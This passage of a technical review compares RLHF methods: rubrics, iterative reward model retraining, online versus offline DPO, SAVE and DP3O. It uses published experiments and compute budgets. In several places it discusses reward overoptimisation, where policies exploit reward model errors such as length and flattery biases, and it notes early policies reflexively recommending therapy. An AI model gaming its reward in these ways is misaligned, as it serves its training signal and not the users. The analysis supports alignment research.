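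The practical advice requires much less sampling than the experiment did. In the worked budget, generating and scoring 200 responses for each of 60,000 prompts would take about 288 units of compute, nearly seven times the whole online pass. A team is unlikely to use that much compute to gain three points. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the worst of five responses as the rejected one and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. With five samples this is the same as the usual method, so a team on a small budget loses nothing by keeping that method. The warning applies to teams that draw many more samples and still use the worst of them all as the rejected response.

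### Comparing two excellent responses

A wide gap is less useful later in training, when the reward model has to rank good responses against each other. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula that shows how much errors in this ranking matter. If the quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under a perfect reward model beats the starting policy 90% of the time. Reversing the reward model's ranking of the worse half of the responses leaves the win rate at 90%, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to 60%. The KL divergence is 1.3 in all three cases, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the difference.

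This conflicts with the advice to use the policy's own responses, because the starting policy seldom writes excellent ones. Stronger models write them easily, but the reward model trained on pairs of their responses was the worst of the three. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a prompt, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 writes the rubric, and a smaller model checks responses against it.

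To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 reads two responses and adds or rewrites criteria to distinguish them. In one example, a girl has pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes and called it an emergency. Each scored 18 out of 20 on the first rubric, but only one mentioned the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis. The refined rubric included the scan, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

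The table gives results for rubrics refined with different response pairs. The less capable model is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the more capable one is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns show how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs from a strong model and on pairs from a weak one, with ties counted as errors.

| Pairs used to refine each rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
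|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One from the less capable model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One from the more capable model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four from the more capable model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four from a pool of 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Using better responses improved the rubrics, and most of the improvement in agreement was on strong pairs, which is consistent with the formula. Rubrics refined with several strong pairs also delayed overoptimisation in longer runs. The benefit of variety is less certain, because drawing the pairs from 16 models added three points in health but less than one in finance, and agreement on strong pairs fell slightly.

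GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which favours the method, although the improvement on HealthBench suggests that this overlap does not explain all of the gain. Rubrics may also introduce their own length bias, since a longer response can cover more rubric items.

With one pair per prompt, a scoring model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses led to a win rate of 22.4%, and rubrics refined with the same responses led to 26.5%. The value of a pair therefore depends partly on how a team extracts information from it. A label records only which response won, while a written criterion also records why and can leave out differences in style unrelated to quality.

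### Whether the pairs are the only limit

The rubric experiment also weakens the claim that a reward model is only as good as its response pairs. Rubrics written without any pairs raised the policy's win rate from 10.8% to 21.7%, about as much as the scoring model trained on 5,000 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The information in those rubrics came from GPT-4.1's own training.

An ordinary reward model benefits from earlier training too. It starts as a language model that has already learned something about what makes an answer correct, so it needn't split the credit evenly between correctness and length, as the two-feature model did. It may favour either one from the start, and although the pairs don't determine which, the starting model might.

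Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, use this existing knowledge to expand a small dataset. Their method, LENS, takes the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B uses internally to represent each labelled response. A small network produces slightly altered versions of these numbers, and the reward model trains on the altered pairs with the original labels. They report that, starting from 1,000 labelled pairs, LENS produces better reward models than adding pairs written and labelled by language models. It also generates the new pairs 18 times as fast. They tested the reward models with best-of-16 sampling, which optimises against them only lightly.

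Small alterations like these probably wouldn't separate correctness from length, because an altered version of a long correct response still represents a long correct response. Tao and colleagues prove that the altered pairs approximately keep the original preference order, so the old labels are safe to reuse, but the new pairs also repeat most of what the old ones had in common. Their method makes better use of comparisons a team already has.

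In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models trained on the same comparisons suffered less from overoptimisation, so the claim that size can't help is false as stated. Size helps when the pairs contain a pattern that a small model can't learn, but it can't be relied on to help when two explanations fit the pairs equally well.

Labels can be wrong even when the responses are ideal. If annotators accidentally mark the wrong response in 20% of pairs, their agreement with the better response falls from 95% to 77%, and its fitted lead shrinks from about 3 points to 1.2. The better response still ranks higher, and more labels reduce the uncertainty. A shared bias is worse. If annotators prefer long answers, they may choose the long wrong response over the short correct one, and the pairs that should separate the two weights will instead train the reward model to favor length. Lambert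 lists several such biases, including a preference for flattery and a tendency to judge a response by its opening. The gains from Skywork's guidelines and search tools also show that labels matter separately from responses.

Prompts limit which response pairs are possible. If every prompt asks for an essay, a team will find few short correct responses to compare. Adding questions with one-line answers would produce such responses without changing the policy or the annotators.

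A team can also build the comparisons it needs. Lambert describes asking a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without. The poem that follows the instruction becomes the chosen response, so nobody has to label the pair. But he notes that the other poem was also a worse poem, so the pair differs in quality as well as in following the instruction. A team that builds pairs should check that the chosen responses aren't usually also better, longer or more polished. Asghari and colleagues instead automate the search for informative pairs.

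A weaker form of the argument therefore holds. Pretraining, careful labels and a larger reward model can all improve the results from a given set of pairs, but a team can't count on any of them to supply a comparison that the pairs leave out, and more labels of the same kind certainly won't supply it. Whether the responses differ in the right ways seems to matter more than where they came from, at least once the dataset is large.

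Before making any larger purchase, a team can check whether the reward model's training data lacks an important kind of comparison. It can collect 100 pairs that each contain a short correct response and a long wrong one, then see whether the reward model prefers the correct responses. It can do the same for flattery, confident tone or any other trait it suspects the model of rewarding. At $1 a label, each check costs about $100. If the reward model fails one, buying a few hundred more pairs of that kind is a better use of the budget than another online pass against the unchanged reward model.

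## The case for updating the reward model and the policy together

Online training produces the pairs that a reward model gets wrong, so a team doesn't have to invent them. It moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, and the policy's new responses soon include mistakes that the old pairs never exposed. If annotators label those responses, the team can retrain the reward model and then train the policy against a version that no longer makes the same mistakes. Researchers who hold this view would spend compute on online training and a better reward model in alternation, rather than choose between them.

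In the length example, the reward model that split the credit evenly scored a wrong response three points higher than a correct one that was 300 words shorter. A policy trained against it would learn to write long wrong responses. If annotators then compared two responses like these and chose the correct one, which the reward model had given a 5% probability of being chosen, their label would update the reward model about 20 times as strongly as a label that agreed with its ranking. But annotators can make this comparison only if the policy still writes some short correct responses after training.

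### Retraining in rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's reward models became less reliable at higher scores, and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. The team therefore trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. It then trained a new reward model and a new policy on the larger dataset, and repeated the cycle. Because RLHF narrows the range of a policy's responses, the team collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

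Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings than the earlier one. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies. The first policy's reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from models without RLHF. The second's was trained on the same number, drawn equally from that dataset, best-of-n samples and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

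This experiment is old, but humans both supplied the labels and judged the results, which is true of few later experiments. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the RLHF policies' responses and how much from the best-of-n samples. It also leaves out the compute used to train the policies that wrote the new responses.

Each round of labels is harder to learn from than the last. As responses improve, the differences between them become subtler. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the original dataset, 70% of the best-of-n pairs and 67% of the pairs from RLHF policies.

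Fresh responses also help little if annotators answer the wrong question about them. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the *more* harmful of two responses. Their labels showed the reward model what to avoid but included few examples of thoughtful replies to difficult requests. Early policies learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

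Meta ran the same cycle on a larger scale. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. They warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it never sees the new policy's responses, so they gathered labels on responses from the latest versions before each new round of tuning. They produced five successive RLHF versions. The early ones used rejection sampling (fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt), and Meta added PPO at the end.

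The third version was worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from the second version, and the problem went away when later versions also trained on the best samples from all earlier rounds.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT. Human evaluators, who used a different set of prompts, rated the two about equal, with the 70B model winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%. Some of the progress between versions may reflect the growing number of labels. Dong and colleagues cite both projects as evidence for iterative training, but note that the data and training details are not fully public.

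Meta continued to update the reward model and the policy together for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the reward model in each round trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO trained the policy on only the latest batches.

### One small batch at a time

Retraining from scratch takes more compute as rounds get shorter. In the periodic method of Asghari and colleagues, 200,000 labels are split into about eight rounds. Both models train on the first batch eight times, on the second seven times, and so on, which takes about 4.5 times as much training as a single pass over the data. With a new round after every 64 labels, retraining would take more than 1,500 times as much as a single pass.

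Their online method avoids this by changing both models slightly after each batch and never starting again:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The method selects two of the 16, and the simulated annotator chooses between them.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains on the labelled pair, and also on the responses to which the updated reward model gives the highest and lowest scores.
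5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which get no labels. It trains on the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses to each.

Online RLHF selects the pair in step 2 at random. The fourth method in the paper, information-directed exploration, follows the same steps but selects the pair expected to be most informative.

When the policy trains on response $y$, paired with $y'$, the update is

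$$\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

minus the gradient of a KL penalty. $P$ is the reward model's prediction that $y$ would win, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make $y$ more likely. The penalty holds the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters, so the policy can drift steadily away from its starting point.

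Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives $y$ a 73% chance of winning, then without the nudge $y$ gets a signal of 0.23 and $y'$ gets −0.23. Policies trained without the nudge improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but produced a worse policy. With the nudge, the policy kept improving at the full learning rate.

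The paper shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that the policy samples only from its five likeliest tokens at each step. For responses sampled at random in this way, the nudge on average raises the combined probability of those five tokens. This would counteract the leak seen in the DPO example, where probability moved to responses that nobody had compared. (If the policy sampled from all its tokens, the nudge would cancel out on average.)

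### Choosing the pair by uncertainty

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the method must pick the one whose label would improve the reward model most. A prediction near 50% is a poor guide because the two responses may be equally good, which makes the label random, or one may be better and the reward model hasn't learned which.

To tell these cases apart, Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small predictors to the reward model. Each predictor sums the outputs of two networks with random starting weights, one that never changes and one that trains on the labels. After training, all 100 give similar predictions for the kinds of response that annotators have compared, but their random weights make their predictions differ on other kinds. Together, the predictors add well under 5% to the reward model's size.

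The method then selects the pair for which the predicted probability of winning varies most across the 100 predictors. If all of them predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, so the method sends this pair to the annotator.

In the length example, the three sets of weights gave the same prediction whenever the correct response was longer, and very different predictions when it was shorter. An ensemble containing all three would therefore select a pair with a shorter correct response, the kind the dataset lacked, but only if both responses are among the 16 that the policy wrote.

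### What the tenfold saving is worth

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. At $1 a label, that would save more than $180,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did much better than the offline method.

Besides using fresh labels, the fully online methods differ from the offline one by training on the best and worst of 16 responses, using a second set of prompts without labels, and including the nudge. The periodic method is the cleaner test of renewal because it repeats the offline procedure with labels on newer responses.

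Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from each batch of labels, without a reward model. Their best attempt improved somewhat on the offline method but wasn't competitive with online RLHF. This may be partly because a reward model lets the policy learn from responses the annotator hasn't seen. The online policy trains on eight responses for every label, and the annotator has seen at most two or three of them.

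The experiment held the number of labels equal, but not the compute. The table shows estimated compute, again in units of $10^{18}$ FLOPs, under the same assumptions as the worked budget, with 8-billion-parameter models and 500-token prompts and responses.

| Step | Offline, 200,000 labels | Information-directed, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| Training the reward model | 19.2 | 1.9 |
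| Scoring responses | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| Computing the KL penalty | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Updating the policy | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Total | 60.8 | 33.0 |

Information-directed exploration uses more than five times as much compute per label, but it needs so few labels that its total compute is about half as much. This rough count assumes one pass over the prompts for each method, but it suggests that the saving in labels didn't come from using far more compute.

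Time is a bigger obstacle. With a batch size of 64, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 batches, and training can't continue until each one is complete. With the weekly deliveries Lambert describes, training would take six years. A team would need annotators on call who can finish a batch in minutes, or an AI model to supply the labels.

The simulated annotator is a more serious weakness in the evidence. The same Gemini-based reward model supplies the labels and scores the final policies, so if it gives higher scores for some irrelevant feature, the method that learns this bias fastest gets the highest win rate. An independent judge, or a smaller trial with people, would show how much of the advantage remains. Asghari and colleagues also say they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

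The paper's most striking number is a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. This is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the following curve to the win rates of each method, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the projection extends the new method's curve by a factor of five and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. A rise from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at one million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold. The tenfold saving was measured, so it is the better figure for planning, though it too comes from a simulation.

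### Whether compute can replace new labels

If fresh responses are so useful, a reward model might learn something from them without anyone labelling them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tested this with a method called SAVE. (This is Xiaobo Wang's group, not the one behind InCo-DPO.)

SAVE gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a given prompt. During online training, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. SAVE treats responses that score above the predicted average as good and those below it as bad, and trains the reward model to move the two groups' scores further apart. The policy then trains on the same responses with the updated scores. At first, SAVE ignores responses within about 1.1 points of the predicted average when training the reward model, but this margin shrinks to zero by the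 middle of training.

The dividing line matters because simply pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest would create false preferences. In one example, the policy named the topic of a passage as "Color cinematography" in one response and "Color motion-picture photography" in another, both of which are correct. The reward model scored them 7.5 and 7.7, above its predicted average of 5.4, so SAVE counted both as good. The simpler method would have paired them and trained the reward model to prefer one phrase to the other.

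The starting point was the 3B version of Skywork's V2 reward model. The table gives average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks, and its columns show which policy generated the responses.

| Further training of the reward model | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| On a fixed set of labelled pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring response against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
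| SAVE, with the group's actual average as the line | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The large drop probably occurs because, with the actual average as the dividing line, some responses count as bad even when the whole group is good. SAVE itself beats further training on fixed pairs by only 0.3 points with one policy and 0.9 with the other. Replacing GRPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm changed the second result by up to 0.8 points, so the advantage is hardly larger than the effect of an unrelated setting.

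Wang and colleagues then tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-5.2 as the opponent and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Qwen3 4B started with a length-controlled win rate of 50.0%. GRPO against the original reward model raised it to 51.7%, and training both models together with SAVE raised it to 53.3%. A fresh policy trained against the finished SAVE reward model did best, at 54.2%. On the second version of Arena-Hard, training against the original reward model lowered the win rate from 31.9% to 30.2%, while the fresh policy reached 33.9%. With 805 prompts on AlpacaEval, chance could explain a gap of two or three points, though the fresh policy also did best with Qwen2.5.

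SAVE adds very little to the cost of training. On four A100 GPUs, it increased training time from 26 hours to 29 and peak memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes. Even at $4.50 per GPU-hour, the 12 extra GPU-hours cost $54, about as much as 54 human labels. Training the fresh policy requires a second full run.

SAVE's weakness is that it trains the reward model on that model's own judgments. If the reward model scores a long wrong response above the threshold, SAVE raises that score further, and nothing in the data can correct the error. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training produces hard examples for the reward model, but they measure difficulty by the reward model's own classification, and their proof doesn't show that this classification is right. SAVE may make a good reward model slightly more consistent, but people still have to supply any preferences missing from the original labels.

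### Judges and rubrics that change during training

Fixed judges have the same problem as fixed reward models. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes how a critic can become mismatched to a policy as the policy improves. It cites DR Tulu, an Allen Institute for AI research model whose developers update a store of rubrics as the policy trains.

*SPARK* (2025) uses a single model as both policy and judge. The model trains on problems with checkable answers and also learns to judge by evaluating its own attempts at them. A program checks the attempts, so the judge learns from reliable labels without annotators. This avoids the circularity in SAVE, but it works only if skill at judging mathematics carries over to judging qualities such as tact.

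Two newer methods differ in how they decide when to update the scorer. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews the whole reward system after a set number of policy updates, including the rubrics and the rules for combining their scores, and uses the policy's recent responses to decide whether to change it. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches from training the policy to training the model that writes the rubrics when the rubrics keep giving similar scores to all responses in a group, which leaves GRPO without a useful training signal. It returns to the policy once the rubrics stop improving. This rule seems more efficient, since a scorer that still separates good responses from bad ones does not need updating. However, a scorer that gives responses clearly different scores but ranks them in the wrong order would not trigger a switch.

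### What happens over repeated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether updating the reward model stops overoptimisation or only postpones it. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million and 160 million, and a gold evaluator with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the evaluator labelled 1,000 pairs from the latest policy. The researchers then trained a new reward model on labelled pairs and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

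Updating the reward model helped even when the training set did not grow. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs, or on a mixture of 1,000 from all rounds, produced clearly better policies in round four than in round one. At a KL divergence above about 200, the first-round policy's true reward fell below zero, while later policies that had restarted from the fine-tuned model stayed above zero. Training on all the labels together worked better still, which is also what Meta did for Llama 3. Averaging the old reward models' scores or parameters was not clearly better than using the latest model, although averaging scores worked better with larger reward models.

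The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns, because the benefit of $k$ stages grows only with $\log k$.

Where the policy starts in each round matters a great deal. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

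This seems to contradict Asghari and colleagues, whose policy never restarts. The interval between labels probably explains the difference. Wolf and colleagues train the policy for thousands of steps against one reward model, which gives it time to exploit the reward model's errors and lose variety before new labels arrive. Asghari and colleagues correct the reward model after every 64 labels, though they still needed the nudge to prevent collapse. A team that can collect labels only in large batches should therefore pool them and restart the policy each time. SAVE's best policy also came from a restart.

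Suppose the team in the worked budget follows this advice and buys its 60,000 human labels in four rounds of 15,000. Training the reward models costs about $125 and the four online passes cost about $4,700, compared with $1,230 in total for a single round. The extra $3,600 is 6% of the $60,000 label bill, so the team breaks even if updating both models each round reduces the number of labels it needs by 6%.

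With AI labels, the same $3,600 is six times the total cost of the labels and would buy at least 360,000 more, so repeated full passes are much harder to justify. The team can reduce the cost by shortening the early passes, because they mainly serve to produce responses worth labelling. Shorter passes also give the policy less time to overoptimise.

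## Whether the gain from online training comes from fresh samples or from the reward model

Updating the reward model with new labels helps, as expected, because the labels add information. It is harder to explain why online training usually beats offline training even without new labels. Suppose two teams have the same starting policy and the same 60,000 labelled pairs. One trains its policy on the pairs with DPO. The other fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains its policy on fresh responses scored by that model. The second team's policy is usually better, even though both teams have the same information about what people want.

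A result from information theory called the data processing inequality makes the puzzle precise. Write $\theta$ for people's preferences, $D$ for the labels and $S$ for the reward model's scores on fresh responses. If the scores depend on people's preferences only through the labels, then

$$I(\theta; S) \le I(\theta; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Sampling can't add anything either, because the policy draws its tokens with random numbers that have nothing to do with what people prefer. In the three-response example, the reward model's score for the advice to call in sick was only an extrapolation from the same labels.

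The puzzle arises only if the reward model starts from the same language model as the policy and is trained on the same labels. A larger reward model, or one trained on other people's data, brings in new information.

The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but a training method may not use all of it. So online training must make better use of the same labels, and what a team should spend depends on how it does that. In the worked budget, the online route costs about $1,230, including the reward model. If the gain comes from the reward model, the team could fit one, relabel the 60,000 pairs with it, and train offline on the new labels for about $140. If offline training falls behind only because its loss is bad at keeping the policy near its starting point, a corrected loss might cost little more than plain DPO, which costs about $70. If the gain comes from fresh samples,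 the team has to pay for generation.

### Training an offline policy on online data

Tang and colleagues tested five explanations on four datasets: summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Arena. They trained both the online and the offline policies with IPO, a close relative of DPO. Let $\Delta$ be how much the log probability of the chosen response has changed since the start of training, minus how much that of the rejected response has changed. The DPO loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, while the IPO loss, $(\beta\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, is lowest at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$. With their default $\beta$ of 0.1, this is $\Delta = 5$, where the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 148 times what they were at the start of training.

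At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons on all four datasets, and their best results were higher. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the online advantage, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths offline but only one setting online. But equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal compute, so the result doesn't show which method performs better for the same compute.

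Their most informative experiment tests whether online training does better because it covers more kinds of response. They saved every pair the online run generated, with the preference model's labels, and trained an offline policy on the same pairs in random order. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. The policy trained in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that slightly old responses work about as well as fresh ones.

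This is also evidence that the reward model doesn't account for the whole gain. The shuffled dataset contained the preference model's label for every pair the online policy had learned from. If offline training had lacked only those labels, the order of the pairs shouldn't have mattered so much.

Better responses also helped only slightly. Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the gold evaluator label them, then trained the starting policy offline on these pairs. Pairs in which the starting policy wrote at least one response worked better. A likely reason is that the starting policy would hardly ever write such excellent responses itself, which is the same mismatch found with InCo-DPO.

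The remaining tests complicate the case for fresh samples. When the loss raised the probability of the winning response and ignored the losing one, offline training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled data also came much closer to the online result on two of the three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The order of the data may therefore matter partly because of weaknesses in small policies and in losses that push two responses apart.

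Tang and colleagues also measured win rates on prompts from the training set. If a reward model helps mainly by generalising better to new prompts, their experiments would understate its benefit.

### Whether scoring is easier to learn than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, begin by proving that, under ideal assumptions, there should be no gain to explain. Suppose every reward model the team could fit is the log probability of some policy it could train, up to a constant for each prompt:

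$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Fitting the labels then picks out one reward model, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. In the simplest version of the proof, reinforcement learning maximises this reward plus a bonus for keeping responses varied, and the best policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. But $e^{\hat r}$ is just $\hat\pi$, the policy that offline training would have found directly. The result holds for any number of labels, however few responses they cover. (The coverage theorem favours online training because it assumes the reward model's scores are bounded, while DPO's implied reward is not.)

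In practice, online training still helped. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using reward models that started from the same checkpoint as the policy and were trained on the same labels. In a single online round, the policy generated 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst, and the policy trained on that pair with DPO. The offline policy used the same loss, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy scored 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the labels. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

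Their explanation is that a model that scores replies well is simpler than one that writes them well. To score a reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation, a model can read the whole text and check whether it acknowledges the stress and gives usable advice. To write the reply, it has to choose every token while considering what could follow. DPO has to learn the harder task from the labels, because its implied reward is computed from the policy's token probabilities. The two-stage method first learns the simple scorer, then searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple scorer.

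This would resolve the puzzle without violating the data processing inequality. The bias toward simple scorers comes from the training rather than the labels, and it prevents many mistakes if true preferences are fairly simple. The advantage should disappear with unlimited labels.

Swamy and colleagues tested this on tasks where scoring is no easier than writing. When the summaries were two words long, the online round added about one point. They also replaced human-like preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Scoring then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. In this test the online round added nothing, although more offline training still helped slightly.

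Both results fit their explanation, but other explanations predict them too. When the policy writes only two words, it has far fewer possible responses, so the labelled pairs cover more of them and fresh samples add less. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model isn't given the reference summary for a new prompt, so it may be inaccurate. Online training against an inaccurate reward model should fail whatever its usual advantage is.

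Swamy and colleagues offer a stronger argument against fresh samples as the main cause of the gain. When they added enough prompts to nearly triple the online dataset, the win rate barely changed. If redundant samples helped by making the policy easier to optimise, adding more should have raised the win rate further.

Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They built a dataset of response pairs written by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round from the starting policy only matched offline DPO, because it amounted to relabelling the same kind of samples with the reward model, but an online round from the offline DPO policy still improved on offline DPO. So in this case, the reward model helped only when the policy's responses had shifted away from the labelled ones.

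### The reward model inside DPO

A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model, while an explicit reward model is trained separately. If an explicit model learns more from the same labels, that difference explains part of the gain from online training.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar data than an explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO differs from the explicit model in two ways, because it splits the reward across tokens and also measures it relative to the starting policy. When they added these changes one at a time, each lowered accuracy, even on familiar data. The explicit model was the most accurate, followed by the version that only split the reward across tokens, and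 then DPO. The ranking was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new samples.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar difference in accuracy but doubted that it mattered. Their preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. However, the more accurate offline policies didn't write noticeably better responses than the less accurate ones, and the online policies, which wrote the best responses, ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time. A policy's accuracy as a classifier is therefore a poor predictor of how good its responses are, but this doesn't show that the accuracy of the reward model supervising it is unimportant.

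*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) proposes that implicit reward models learn worse because they memorise. (This is Wenbo Zhang's group, not the one behind *Chasing the Tail*.) They assigned the labels in a preference dataset at random, so there was nothing to learn, and trained an implicit reward model (DPO) and an explicit one on it for three epochs. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, and it got worse on correctly labelled pairs. The explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing.

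They attribute this to the output layer. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the layer that chooses the next token has about 103 million parameters, while the layer that returns a single score has about 2,000. This can't be the whole reason, because training also changes the billion or so parameters beneath the output layer, and those could probably memorise the labels too, given enough training. Still, the experiment shows that DPO memorises much faster under matched settings, which is enough to matter in practice.

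### Using the reward model without fresh samples

If the explicit reward model is the useful part, a team should be able to keep it and skip the sampling. The method of Zhang and colleagues, called DP3O, fits a reward model to the labelled pairs and uses it to give each of those pairs a soft label, which is a probability instead of a verdict. If $\hat p$ is the reward model's probability that the annotator's chosen response is better, the policy trains towards the target

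$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. Suppose an annotator chose a response that the reward model gives only a 30% chance of being better. DPO trains the policy toward a 100% preference for that response. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 65%, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is 30%, so training favors the response the annotator rejected. This can help without any new information, because the reward model combines evidence from thousands of similar pairs, while a single label may be a mistake.

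Zhang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 7B gold evaluator to relabel the pairs and judge the results. The policy and the reward model were both 2.8B Pythia models that started from the same checkpoint. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one with the starting policy and one with the preferred responses in the data. The last two columns give the results after Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels.

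| Method | Training hours | Win rate | 30% of labels flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Offline DPO with soft labels (DP3O) | 1.55 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

The abstract calls DP3O's performance "comparable to iterative DPO", but in this table it closes only half of the gap. The remaining 4.7 points are too large a difference to result from the choice of 2,500 test prompts, though variation between training runs could account for some of it. "Comparable" better describes the test on Mistral 7B, where the two methods scored about the same and DP3O took roughly half the time.

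The reward model's individual probabilities matter, not just the softening of the labels. When Zhang and colleagues softened every label by the same 30%, the win rate fell to 54.7% with one method and 58.3% with another, both below plain DPO. Replacing the explicit reward model with DPO's implicit one also gave worse results.

Soft labels helped larger models only modestly. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. Without length control, the Llama result was 0.2 points lower than plain DPO's. The DPO figures come from another paper, so small differences mean little.

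### When the labels are very noisy

With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O beats iterative DPO by five points. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO wins only 17% of comparisons with its starting policy, while both offline methods stay slightly above 50%.

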